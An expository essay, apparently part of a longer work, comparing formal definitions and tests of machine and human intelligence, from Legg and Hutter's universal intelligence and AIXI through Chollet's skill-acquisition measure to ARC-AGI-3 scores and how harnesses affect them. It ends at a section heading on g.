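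An agent's success in an environment is its expected total reward, but totals depend on how long the agent has. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36, but the second moves ahead after 640 cycles. AI researchers usually deal with this by discounting later rewards. If each cycle of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten cycles away is worth about 0.42, and the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter reject this because some task will always need a longer horizon. They allow only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, so the value of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is

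$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \leq 1$$

where $r_i$ is the reward in cycle $i$ and $\mathbf{E}$ means the expected value. The coin game satisfies this if a correct guess pays 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. Always guessing one head then has a value of 0.5, and always guessing two has a value of 0.25.

The "wide range of environments" consists of every environment that a computer could simulate. This includes games of chance, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities. There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all count equally, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. They base this on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although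 the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

To measure simplicity, they use Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity $K$ of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a fixed computer, the reference machine, print that string. A trillion zeros have a low complexity, because a short loop prints them all, whereas most long random strings have no description much shorter than themselves. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Universal intelligence is the weighted sum

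$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $E$ is the set of all computable environments with a total reward of at most 1.

Complexity in this sense differs from difficulty. A complex environment can be very easy, for example if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity because an agent has to guess what kind of environment it is in, and Occam's razor applies to those guesses.

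### Two agents and three environments

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 10 bits. Agent A does well in the two simple ones and gets nothing in the complex one. Agent B does a little worse in the simple ones but earns the maximum in the complex one.

| Complexity | Weight | A's value | B's value | A's weighted value | B's weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
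| 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.225 | 0.175 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.056 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Total | | | | 0.281 | 0.220 |

A ranks higher, although only B can solve the complex environment. B's perfect result there adds less than 0.001 to its total, and B would have to beat A by the same margin in 65 environments of that complexity to overtake A.

This is partly what Legg and Hutter intended. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, plays one fairly complex game superbly but can do nothing else, so its universal intelligence is very low. They argue that a far simpler program would score higher because it can exploit at least some structure in a great many environments. The program records which actions have earned the most reward after each observation and picks the best one nine times out of ten.

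More capable agents also score higher in their examples. In one environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over two cycles, climbing and sliding earns the agent about five times as much reward as resting. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest, except when it climbs by chance, whereas an agent that looks two rewards ahead will climb.

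### A scale without a norm group

Unlike an IQ, an agent's universal intelligence doesn't change when other agents improve, and it has a definite value even if there are no others.

The highest possible universal intelligence belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises the sum defining the measure. Hutter formed its name from AI and the Greek letter $\xi$ (xi). AIXI starts by treating $2^{-K(\mu)}$ as the probability that it is in environment $\mu$. After each cycle, it shifts its belief towards the environments that best predicted what it has just seen. It then considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

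AIXI has the highest average performance across all environments, but other agents can do better in particular ones. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with prior knowledge of Earth would outperform AIXI here. AIXI couldn't be trusted to drive a car, for example, although it would do better than Google's driving system in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

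No one knows where people would fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter expect a person to do well in extremely simple environments, but note that much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. They wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might score higher than people.

### A definition that nobody can calculate

No program can calculate $K$ for every string, so $\Upsilon$ isn't computable either. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence, roughly, as one with no pattern that a program could use to compress it, and no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence meets this definition. If they had instead defined randomness as passing certain checks, somebody could have built a patterned sequence that passed them all.

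This is a good defence of the formula as a definition, but the formula is still useful mainly for proofs about idealised agents, since it can't be used to score a particular person or AI system. To get a score, a tester has to replace $K$ with something computable and choose a finite sample of environments. Both steps bring back some of the arbitrary choices the formula was meant to remove.

### The choice of reference machine

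Complexity depends on which computer runs the programs. Any universal machine can run another's programs if it first loads a translator, so a string's complexity on one machine can exceed its complexity on the other by at most the length of the translator. But weight halves with each added bit of complexity, so a difference of eight bits changes the weight by a factor of 256.

In the example with three environments, if a second reference machine assigns 10 bits to the 2-bit environment and 2 bits to the 10-bit environment, A's total falls to 0.057 and B's rises to 0.294. B then ranks far above A, even though neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this problem in 2007, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the choice was between simple reference machines.

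Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without such a restriction the effect can be almost total. For example, a reference machine can give 99.9% of the weight to one environment, in which the agent's first action leads either to a reward of 1 forever or to a reward of 0 forever. (Their version discounts later rewards, so values still lie between 0 and 1.) An agent that makes the right first move scores above 0.999, and one that makes the wrong one scores below 0.001, however clever it is afterwards. For any AIXI built on an ordinary machine, there is an environment of this kind in which AIXI's first move is wrong. With a suitable machine, any computable agent can come as close as one likes to the maximum score, even an agent that does nothing.

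A bad machine can also make AIXI perform badly, because AIXI takes its starting beliefs from the machine. Leike and Hutter construct one on which AIXI is about 99% sure that any departure from some fixed policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then expects less than 0.01 from departing, so it never departs as long as it expects more than 0.01 from following the policy. It never finds out that it was wrong, because worlds with and without this punishment look the same to an agent that follows the policy. In a game of predicting bits, AIXI could get stuck with a policy that is right one time in three, which is worse than tossing a coin.

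Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI is optimal doesn't show that AIXI is better than other agents. He proved that no agent can do better than AIXI in one environment without doing worse in another. Leike and Hutter prove that this is true of every agent, however bad, because for each agent some environment rewards exactly what it does.

Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. The requirement also gives little protection against contrived machines. The machine that makes AIXI obey the fixed policy needs only seven extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, although translating in the other direction takes more. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by working out how easily they simulate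 one another, but failed because the calculation has no stable answer.

Hutter co-wrote both papers, and in the second he and Leike call Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective". That seems right if any reference machine is allowed, but choosing one in advance, for reasons unrelated to the agents, gives a definite ranking. So the formula avoids the need for a norm group, although anyone who reports a ranking based on it has to name the reference machine.

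### Simple environments and free lunches

The example with agents A and B also shows how quickly the weights fall as complexity rises. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that the roughly 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would have about 95% of the total weight. An agent that did badly in these simple environments would get a low score even if it excelled in complex ones. They also doubt that an agent that solves everything below 20 bits and nothing above it is really more intelligent than one that does reasonably well everywhere.

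Some concentration is unavoidable, since any set of weights with a finite total must put 95% of that total on a finite number of environments. But how fast the weights fall is a choice. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention one proposal to leave out all environments below some minimum complexity, and another to make the weights decline very slowly. The first makes it hard to measure weak agents, and it isn't clear what the minimum should be. They also partly defend simple environments on the grounds that complex ones are full of simple patterns. For instance, an environment might behave in one simple way if the agent's first action is "left" and in another if it is "right". Its program has to describe both behaviours, but any one agent meets only one of them.

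Critics have also objected that universal intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, the theorem is that all search methods perform equally well on average when every possible problem has equal weight. For example, an agent might see the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and have to predict the third. If all eight possible sequences are equally likely, the rule "repeat the last bit" is right for four of them, and so is every other rule.

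Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply, because their weights aren't equal. Suppose that 000 and 111 have a probability of 1/4 each and the other six sequences have 1/12 each. Predicting that the last bit will repeat is then right two thirds of the time, and predicting the opposite is right one third of the time. The reply is correct, but it shows that one agent can be generally better than another only if some problems count for more than others. A high $\Upsilon$ is useful only to the extent that the problems people care about resemble those that have short programs. Legg and Hutter grant that some other theorem might limit how well computable agents can do, though they knew of none.

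### Thinking time

In the original formula, the environment does not change until the agent acts, so an agent that replies in a second has the same universal intelligence as one that takes a century over each action, if their actions are the same. Even an extremely large table of stored answers would count as intelligent. Leike and Hutter note that a table of AIXI's actions for enough early cycles would score almost as well as AIXI, as long as later rewards carry little weight.

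Legg and Hutter accept that their measure doesn't reward agents for using little computation. They argue that if limited computing power is a fact of nature, a definition doesn't need to mention it. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. Their measure does reward learning from few observations, which is a kind of efficiency.

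Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that ignoring computation makes intelligence look easier to build than it is. If computation time doesn't count, an exhaustive search through every possibility may be good enough, even if it is too slow to be useful. An agent that acts sensibly at once and improves its answer when it has longer also seems more adaptable than one that produces nothing until much later. These arguments show that $\Upsilon$ leaves out an important part of real problem-solving, but they don't settle whether speed is part of intelligence or a separate quantity to report alongside it. The AI researcher François Chollet later centred his definition on a different kind of efficiency, which is how little experience a system needs to acquire new skills.

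### The anytime intelligence test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe set out to turn the formula into a test that could measure the intelligence of a person, an animal or a machine, whether fast or slow. They also wanted to be able to stop the test at any time and get an approximate score, which would become more accurate the longer the test ran.

They first take a finite sample of environments and limit the number of cycles in each. Instead of using $K$, they measure complexity by adding the length of the environment's program to the base-2 logarithm of its longest response time. A 20-bit program whose slowest response takes 1,024 steps has a complexity of 30, and one whose slowest response takes about a million steps has a complexity of about 40. Slow environments therefore rarely appear in the sample, and the agent doesn't have to wait hours to see the result of an action.

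Many simple environments, such as one that gives the same reward forever, are useless for testing intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore keep only those in which, at every point, the agent's actions can still affect its rewards within a set number of cycles. This rules out some ordinary games, such as draughts, in which a player can reach a position where every move loses. Draughts would qualify if its scoring system gave more points for losing slowly.

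They also change the rewards. In Legg and Hutter's version, the total reward can't exceed 1, so environments tend to give most of it early, and an agent that takes time to learn may have little left to gain. In the new version, each reward lies between −1 and 1, the score is the average reward per cycle, and a random agent must average 0. In one of their examples, a white ball and a black ball appear in two of three cells, and the agent presses one of three buttons to choose a cell. It gains 1 for the white ball's cell, loses 1 for the black ball's cell, and gets 0 for the empty one. Only four of the six possible arrangements occur, so always pressing the first button averages 0.5, while always pressing the second or the third averages −0.25. Random pressing averages 0. An agent that learned to always choose the white ball's cell would average 1.

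In complex environments, long tests are more reliable than short ones, which may not distinguish a clever agent from a random one. The anytime test adapts to the agent so that it spends the available time on environments near the agent's level. This avoids having to decide in advance how much simple and complex environments should count. The test produces one overall score, whereas Hernández-Orallo later proposed separately measuring how evenly an agent succeeds across problems of equal difficulty.

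Speed affects an agent's score when a test has a time limit. Suppose two agents each have a minute in the ball game, and both need five cycles to discover the rule. An agent that acts once a second has 55 cycles left to earn the full reward, so it averages about 0.92. An agent that takes 20 seconds over each action gets only three cycles and never discovers the rule. An agent that presses buttons at random averages 0 at any speed, so speed alone isn't enough. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe versions of their test that count time and versions that ignore it, so a tester can choose whether to include speed in the score.

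Hernández-Orallo's C-test, an earlier test from the same line of research, asks people to continue series of letters whose complexity he had calculated, such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). People's scores correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But in 2003 Dowe and P. Sanghi presented a fairly simple program that got respectable scores on some typical IQ tests, though it was nearly useless at anything else. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took this to confirm that the C-test, which resembles those tests, could measure at most part of intelligence. This was one reason for moving from fixed series to environments that respond to the agent's actions.

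The group then compared people and programs directly, beginning with *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011). A year later, in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) still found that most tests in practical use lacked both a mathematical foundation and the ability to measure every kind of system. Comparing people with programs also checks the test itself. If a narrow program matched adults, as the one that took IQ tests nearly did, the most likely explanation would be that the test's sample of environments had left out most of what adults can do.

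## Intelligence as relative ability and speed at solving problems

With enough time, a solver can find the answer to any problem whose answers it can check, by trying every possible answer. Several definitions of intelligence therefore limit the solver's time, computing power or data, and measure what it achieves within those limits. Most work better for comparing two solvers than for placing one on the kind of universal scale Legg and Hutter wanted.

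### Tests against the clock

Warren D. Smith (2006), in *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (abbreviated version)*, describes an intelligence test as a pair of programs. A problem generator produces an endless series of problems, and a solution checker scores the answers. The solver can test any number of answers with the checker before asking for the next problem, but only its final answer to each problem counts. Its result is its total score by time $T$, so a solver that spends longer on one problem loses points it could have earned on later ones.

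The solver gets no instructions and has to work out what the problems mean from its scores. Smith (2006) gives several examples in the longer *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (and consequences)*. In one, the generator scrambles a Rubik's cube with $D$ random moves, and a solution in $M$ moves earns $12D/(1+M)$ points, rounded up. For a ten-move scramble, a nine-move solution earns 12 points and a 29-move solution earns 4. In another, the solver integrates a formula, and the checker differentiates the answer to see if that gives the original formula.

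Both programs have to run quickly, so the tests can only include problems whose answers a computer can check quickly (roughly the class NP). Finding a proof of a theorem in under 500 pages qualifies, but composing a good tune doesn't. Smith accepts this restriction because testers couldn't otherwise justify their scores to a sceptic. He also argues that a program able to solve all such problems would be a better mathematician, physicist and programmer than any human.

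Smith judges a solver by the competence it eventually reaches, not by where it starts. Newborn humans can do less than most newborn animals, but nobody concludes from this that they are less intelligent. He therefore calls one solver more intelligent than another if, as $T$ grows without limit, it does at least as well on every test and better on some. On a single test, a solver can start behind another and later overtake it.

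Smith proves that one program can eventually match any competing program on every test at once. The program searches through all possible programs, checks how each would have done on the problems so far, and answers with the best one it has found. It divides its time equally between answering and searching. However, the search time doubles with each extra bit in the competitor's code, so a solver can be the most intelligent in the limit and still be too slow to be useful when time is limited. There are about $10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits, and trying a billion of them per second would take about 40 trillion years.

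Smith also proves that no single test is enough. A program that does as well as possible on one test can be changed to answer wrongly whenever a problem has a particular, easily recognised format. If the test almost never uses that format, the changed program keeps nearly all of its score, but it gets zero on a second test that uses only that format. Smith thinks this shows that Legg and Hutter were mistaken to propose a universal test. However, the theorem covers only tests of the form Smith defines, and universal intelligence is a sum over all computable environments, which no problem generator could administer.

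### Bits of optimization

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) defends a measure he calls optimization power. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, starts from all the outcomes that could have happened and counts how many are at least as good, by the solver's own preferences, as the one it achieved:

$$\text{bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good}}$$

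A solver that reaches one of the best 1,024 outcomes out of about a million scores 10 bits. The measure requires only that outcomes be ranked by preference, so it can compare solvers with different goals. Yudkowsky rejects IQ for this purpose because it is too tied to humans. He compares using it to the Wright brothers designing an aeroplane with a "Fly-Q" test standardised on pigeons.

The number of bits depends on how one counts the outcomes. One commenter on the post pointed out that real solutions often aren't separate, countable items. For example, an engineer might choose a length between 1 and 100 metres, with every length under 10 metres good enough. If every metre counts equally, the good lengths are one eleventh of the range, which is about 3.5 bits. If every doubling counts equally, they are half the range, which is 1 bit.

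Another commenter, Toby, compared two tasks that involve printing ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so only two outputs work (all zeros or all ones) and success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization power. In the second, the output must be a sound file of a pleasant song. Far more outputs work, so success counts as fewer bits, although writing a song is much harder than printing zeros. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems trivial only because people instantly think of the short program that does it. A solver that guessed at random, and learned only whether each guess was right, would find it harder than the song. This is a fair defence of optimization power as a measure of how rare an outcome is. But it means optimization power doesn't measure how much intelligence the solver needed, and Yudkowsky gave no formula for that.

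Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this "makes little sense", and proposed describing a system by a production function, which gives its output on a task for each combination of inputs. Yudkowsky conceded that division was naive. If one mind gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, they have the same ratio, but the second may be much better designed.

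The ratio can be misleading, as a comparison with blind guessing shows. A random guesser needs about $2^{40}$ guesses, or 1.1 trillion, to hit a one-in-$2^{40}$ outcome. If each guess takes one operation, guessing gets about 40 bits from a trillion operations but only about 41 bits from two trillion. The mind with 40 bits has therefore done no better than chance, but a guesser would need about $10^{24}$ operations to match the mind with 80 bits.

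Yudkowsky still wanted to count resources, so that natural selection wouldn't look as intelligent as human engineers, who could do far better with billions of years of experiments. But he doubted that production functions would work. They suit interchangeable goods, but a second copy of a file is worth almost nothing. Market prices can put different resources on one scale, but then the measure relies on the judgement of whoever sets the prices. He concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs can't be ranked.

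The AI researcher Ben Goertzel kept the division. In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), he replaced Legg and Hutter's preference for simple environments with weights for the environments and goals that an agent is likely to meet in practice. His "efficient pragmatic general intelligence" also divides success by computing resources. If an agent always uses the same amount of resources, $Q$, on a given task, the measure is

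$$\sum_{\mu,\,g} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\frac{V_{\mu,g}}{Q_{\mu,g}}$$

where $\nu$ is the weight of environment $\mu$, $\gamma$ is the weight of goal $g$ in that environment, and $V$ is the agent's expected success. Hanson's objection applies here too. An agent that earns 0.9 with nine units of computing gets 0.1 from a task, and an agent that earns only 0.1 with half a unit gets 0.2. The measure prefers the cheap failure to the expensive success, which is reasonable for someone with millions of small tasks and a limited budget, but not for someone with one task that has to succeed.

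### Thurstone's separation of ability and speed

Psychologists had already met this problem in timed tests. In *Ability, Motivation, and Speed* (1937), L. L. Thurstone treated a person's chance of success as a function of the task's difficulty and the time available. He defined ability as the difficulty at which the person would succeed half the time if there were no time limit. He defined speed separately, as how quickly the chance of success rises towards its maximum as more time is allowed.

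A simple formula illustrates the idea, though it isn't Thurstone's own. It multiplies the item response curve by a term for time:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}\left(1-e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

Ability $\theta$ and difficulty $b$ determine the chance of solving a problem given unlimited time, and a smaller $\tau$ means a faster solver. Suppose a slow, able student has $\theta=2$ and $\tau=10$ minutes, while a quick, weaker student has $\theta=0$ and $\tau=1$ minute. On a problem of difficulty 0, the quick student succeeds 32% of the time within a minute and the slow student only 8%. After an hour, the slow student succeeds 88% of the time and the quick one 50%. A one-minute test and a one-hour test would therefore rank them in opposite orders. More speed would never raise the quick student's chance on this problem above 50%.

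### Comparing solvers at every time limit

None of the works above states the following working definition, which combines Yudkowsky's partial ordering with Thurstone's surface. Let $P_A(b,t)$ be the chance that solver A succeeds on a problem of difficulty $b$ within time $t$. A's problem-solving ability is at least as high as B's if

$$P_A(b,t) \geq P_B(b,t) \quad \text{for every } b \text{ and } t$$

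If the two solvers find different problems hard, $b$ can stand for an individual problem instead. The definition covers both ability and speed, and it compares production functions in Hanson's sense, with time as the input.

Here are the hours that three solvers need for three problems. For simplicity, each solver always solves a problem in exactly the time shown.

| Solver | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
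|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| B | 3 | 30 | 300 |
| C | 0.5 | 20 | never |

A ranks above B because, at any time limit, A has solved every problem that B has. B takes three times as long as A on every problem, so the speed ratio is a constant 3. A and C can't be ranked, because C solves problem 1 within half an hour, when A has solved nothing, but A solves problem 2 within 15 hours and C doesn't. B and C can't be ranked either, because C is faster on the first two problems but never solves the third, which B does solve.

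To turn this partial order into a single number, someone has to decide how much each kind of problem is worth. Say each solver spends 300 hours on problems like the first, 300 on ones like the second and 300 on ones like the third. The table below shows how many problems each solver solves, the total score if every problem is worth one point, and the total if the three kinds are worth 1, 10 and 100 points.

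| Solver | Like problem 1 | Like problem 2 | Like problem 3 | Equal points | 1, 10 and 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 30 | 3 | 333 | 900 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 1 | 111 | 300 |
| C | 600 | 15 | 0 | 615 | 750 |

Whether C ranks above A or B depends on the weights. C leads when all problems are worth equal points, and A leads when harder problems are worth more. If problems like the third were worth 1,000 points each, B would also overtake C, by 1,200 to 750. The weights can't change the order of A and B, because B always gets exactly a third of A's score.

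The example also shows that speed can fully replace ability only if the slower solver eventually solves every problem and there is an upper limit to how many times longer it takes than the faster one. A computer three times as fast would make B equal to A on all three problems. Doubling C's speed would let it match A on problem 2, but no increase in speed would let it solve problem 3. A fourth solver that needed 1, 100 and 10,000 hours would take 1, 10 and 100 times as long as A. If this pattern continued, any fixed speed-up would be too small for a hard enough problem, even if the solver always succeeded eventually.

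Also, a faster computer speeds up only the thinking. If B spends 8 of its 30 hours on problem 2 waiting for an experiment, tripling its thinking speed cuts the total to about 15 hours, not 10.

Running more copies of a solver is different from making it faster. If one attempt has a 10% chance of success, 22 independent attempts have a 90% chance of producing at least one right answer. This only helps if someone can recognise that answer, which is why Smith's solution checker matters so much. Extra copies add nothing if they all make the same mistake or if each has no chance of success.

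### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence by how efficiently a system uses information, rather than time. Chollet argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. For instance, a 1960s program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests, using a method its developer had worked out and written into the code. Chollet therefore credits the developer, not the program, with solving them.

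He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill. The system learns from a series of training situations, which he calls a curriculum, and produces a skill program for the task. A training algorithm for video games would be a system, and the finished network that plays one game would be a skill program. A test then measures how well the skill program handles new situations. The intelligence of system $IS$ over a chosen scope of tasks is

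$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} P_C\, \frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving task $T$, and $\omega_T$ is how much the tester values solving it. The sum covers the curricula $C$ after which the system reaches that level, each weighted by its probability $P_C$, so a system that succeeds after only half of the possible curricula loses credit.

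The other terms are fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Priors, $P$, are the part of that solution present in the system before training. Experience, $E$, is the relevant new information the system receives during training. Generalization difficulty, $GD$, is how much of the solution is missing given the system's initial knowledge and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training.

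Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with labelled points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. One of the shortest rules that fits both is that only positive numbers are true. But the test point, −0.1, is also true, so that rule fails. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, because it keeps useful information that the shorter rule discards.

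Suppose the shortest solution is 100 bits long, and two systems both start with 20 of those bits. The unexplained part is 40 bits, so $GD$ is 0.4. The fast learner solves the task after receiving 30 bits of relevant information, so it scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 0.8. The slow learner absorbs nothing the first time and needs to see the same examples twice, so its experience counts as 60 bits and it scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 0.5. A system with the whole solution built in would score zero, because it would have nothing left to generalize.

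Chollet limits his measure of intelligence to tasks within human experience. He rejects universal intelligence because he thinks every measure needs a scope, and that human-relevant tasks are the only scope researchers can meaningfully approach for now. He also wants tests to assume only the knowledge people seem to be born with, which includes basic ideas about objects, agents, numbers and geometry. A system that starts with more would have an unfair advantage.

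Chollet's formula accounts for learning better than Smith's total score, in which learning from fewer examples counts only if it saves time. But like universal intelligence, Chollet's formula has no term for computing time.

Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, likes the idea behind Chollet's measure but finds the mathematics unconvincing. Chollet uses Kolmogorov complexity to calculate program lengths, so his measure depends on the programming language, just as universal intelligence depends on the reference machine. Gurevich takes a task with a generalization difficulty of 1/100 and switches to a language in which every program is a million bits longer. The difficulty rises to 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1, so a task that needed hardly any generalization now seems to depend on it almost entirely.

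The effect on the final score is even larger. Priors and experience are differences between two lengths, so the extra million bits cancel out of them, but not out of the generalization difficulty. The fast learner's score rises from 0.8 to about 20,000 and the slow learner's from 0.5 to about 12,500. They stay in the same order only because both faced the same difficulty. A third system with 5 unexplained bits and 10 bits of priors and experience would originally have scored 0.5, but in the new language it would score about 100,000, more than either learner.

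Gurevich grants that one could, in principle, choose a language with little built-in information. But no program can even approximate these lengths within a known error, and Chollet proves no theorems about his measure. Gurevich concludes that the formalism can serve as inspiration and that the approach doesn't really depend on it. When he asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant for his opinion, Valiant replied that Chollet has a model, but questioned what real phenomenon it corresponds to, since the everyday idea of intelligence is so broad.

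### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's practical answer is a series of benchmarks that test learning on unfamiliar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest one, a collection of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The games don't use words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

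The score compares how many actions an AI system takes with how many people took. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game. For each level, it ranked those who finished by their number of actions and took the upper median as the baseline (for example, third place out of five). If the baseline is $h$ actions and the system takes $a$, its score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

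This is the official scorer's version, as given in *VISTA* (2026). The original paper puts the cap inside the square, although its text also gives 115% as the maximum. A system that matches the baseline gets 100%, and one that takes twice as many actions gets 25%. One that takes ten times as many would get 1%, but the foundation stops official runs at five times the human number of actions, so solutions that need more than that get nothing.

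Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. A system can't score more than the combined weight of the levels it has finished. The final result is the average over all games.

The ratio $a/h$ measures relative speed in actions, but the final score also depends on how many levels the system can solve, so very different systems can get the same score. A system that finishes the first three of five levels at the human rate scores 40%, as does one that finishes all five but takes 58% more actions than people on each. More practice at efficient play might be enough for the second system, but it wouldn't enable the first to solve the last two levels.

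The scores rose extremely quickly in 2026:

| Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No harness, at release | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that in the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

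According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra took fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. It turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. Astra scored 62.7% without an adapter, in a run that cost about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, in a run that cost about $19,000, so Astra with the adapter ranks higher on both score and cost.

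Astra was not the only model with this gap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol improved greatly when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. In cases Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) and were about 3.7 times as fast.

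The headline in TNW is too strong, because a harness can't win the games without a capable model. The results imply that the test measures the model and harness together. Losing one's train of thought after every move would seriously handicap a person too, so part of Astra's shortfall in the Standard harness probably reflects memory and not an inability to learn. The 99.9% seems the better estimate of what Astra can do in practice, but many news reports, including TNW's, wrongly compared it with Sol's 7.8%. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

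Some harnesses do contribute the intelligence themselves, which is why the ARC Prize Foundation excluded harnesses from its official results when the benchmark came out. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness around a few public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter, because retaining earlier reasoning helps with almost any long task and Astra's results come from the foundation's semi-private games.

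### Who chooses the problems and the yardstick

Counting actions is also a choice. The foundation wanted one number to stand for data, time, computing and risk, but the count leaves out an AI system's thinking between moves. Measuring dollars instead would give a different result. If the $19,000 covered the 55 semi-private games, Astra cost about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session in which they completed about nine games on average, plus $5 for each game they solved, or at most about $21 per game. The comparison is rough because the payments weren't meant to measure the cost of human problem-solving. Still, Astra can do better than people on actions while costing more, and then neither ranks above the other on both measures.

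The human baseline affects the score as much as the system's performance does. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applies a similar formula to mazes that have no calibrated human baseline, and sets the reference at 70% of each maze's maximum steps. An agent that uses 70 of 100 steps then scores 100%. With a reference of 50%, the same run would score 51%.

Keeping problems new is also hard. The foundation suspects that leading models were trained on many puzzles resembling its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 matched the puzzles' number codes to the correct colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore made the private games different from the public ones. This helps for a while, but each published result gives developers more reason to train models on similar games.

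The most important choice was to keep only games that people can solve. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person can finish them all. This filter suits the benchmark's stated purpose of finding things that people can do and AI systems can't. But it leaves out every problem that almost no one can solve, including those that AI systems might solve easily. A low score is therefore good evidence that a system lacks some human ability, but a score of 99.9% can't show how far the system's abilities extend beyond human ones.

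## Does g describe a mind or a population?

A tester can, at least in principle, work out universal intelligence or Chollet's measure for a single system. But g is defined only for a group, so critics conclude that it can't explain what lets any one mind solve problems. Most defenders of g accept that it comes from comparing people, but disagree with critics about how much follows from that.

### The Fly-Q argument

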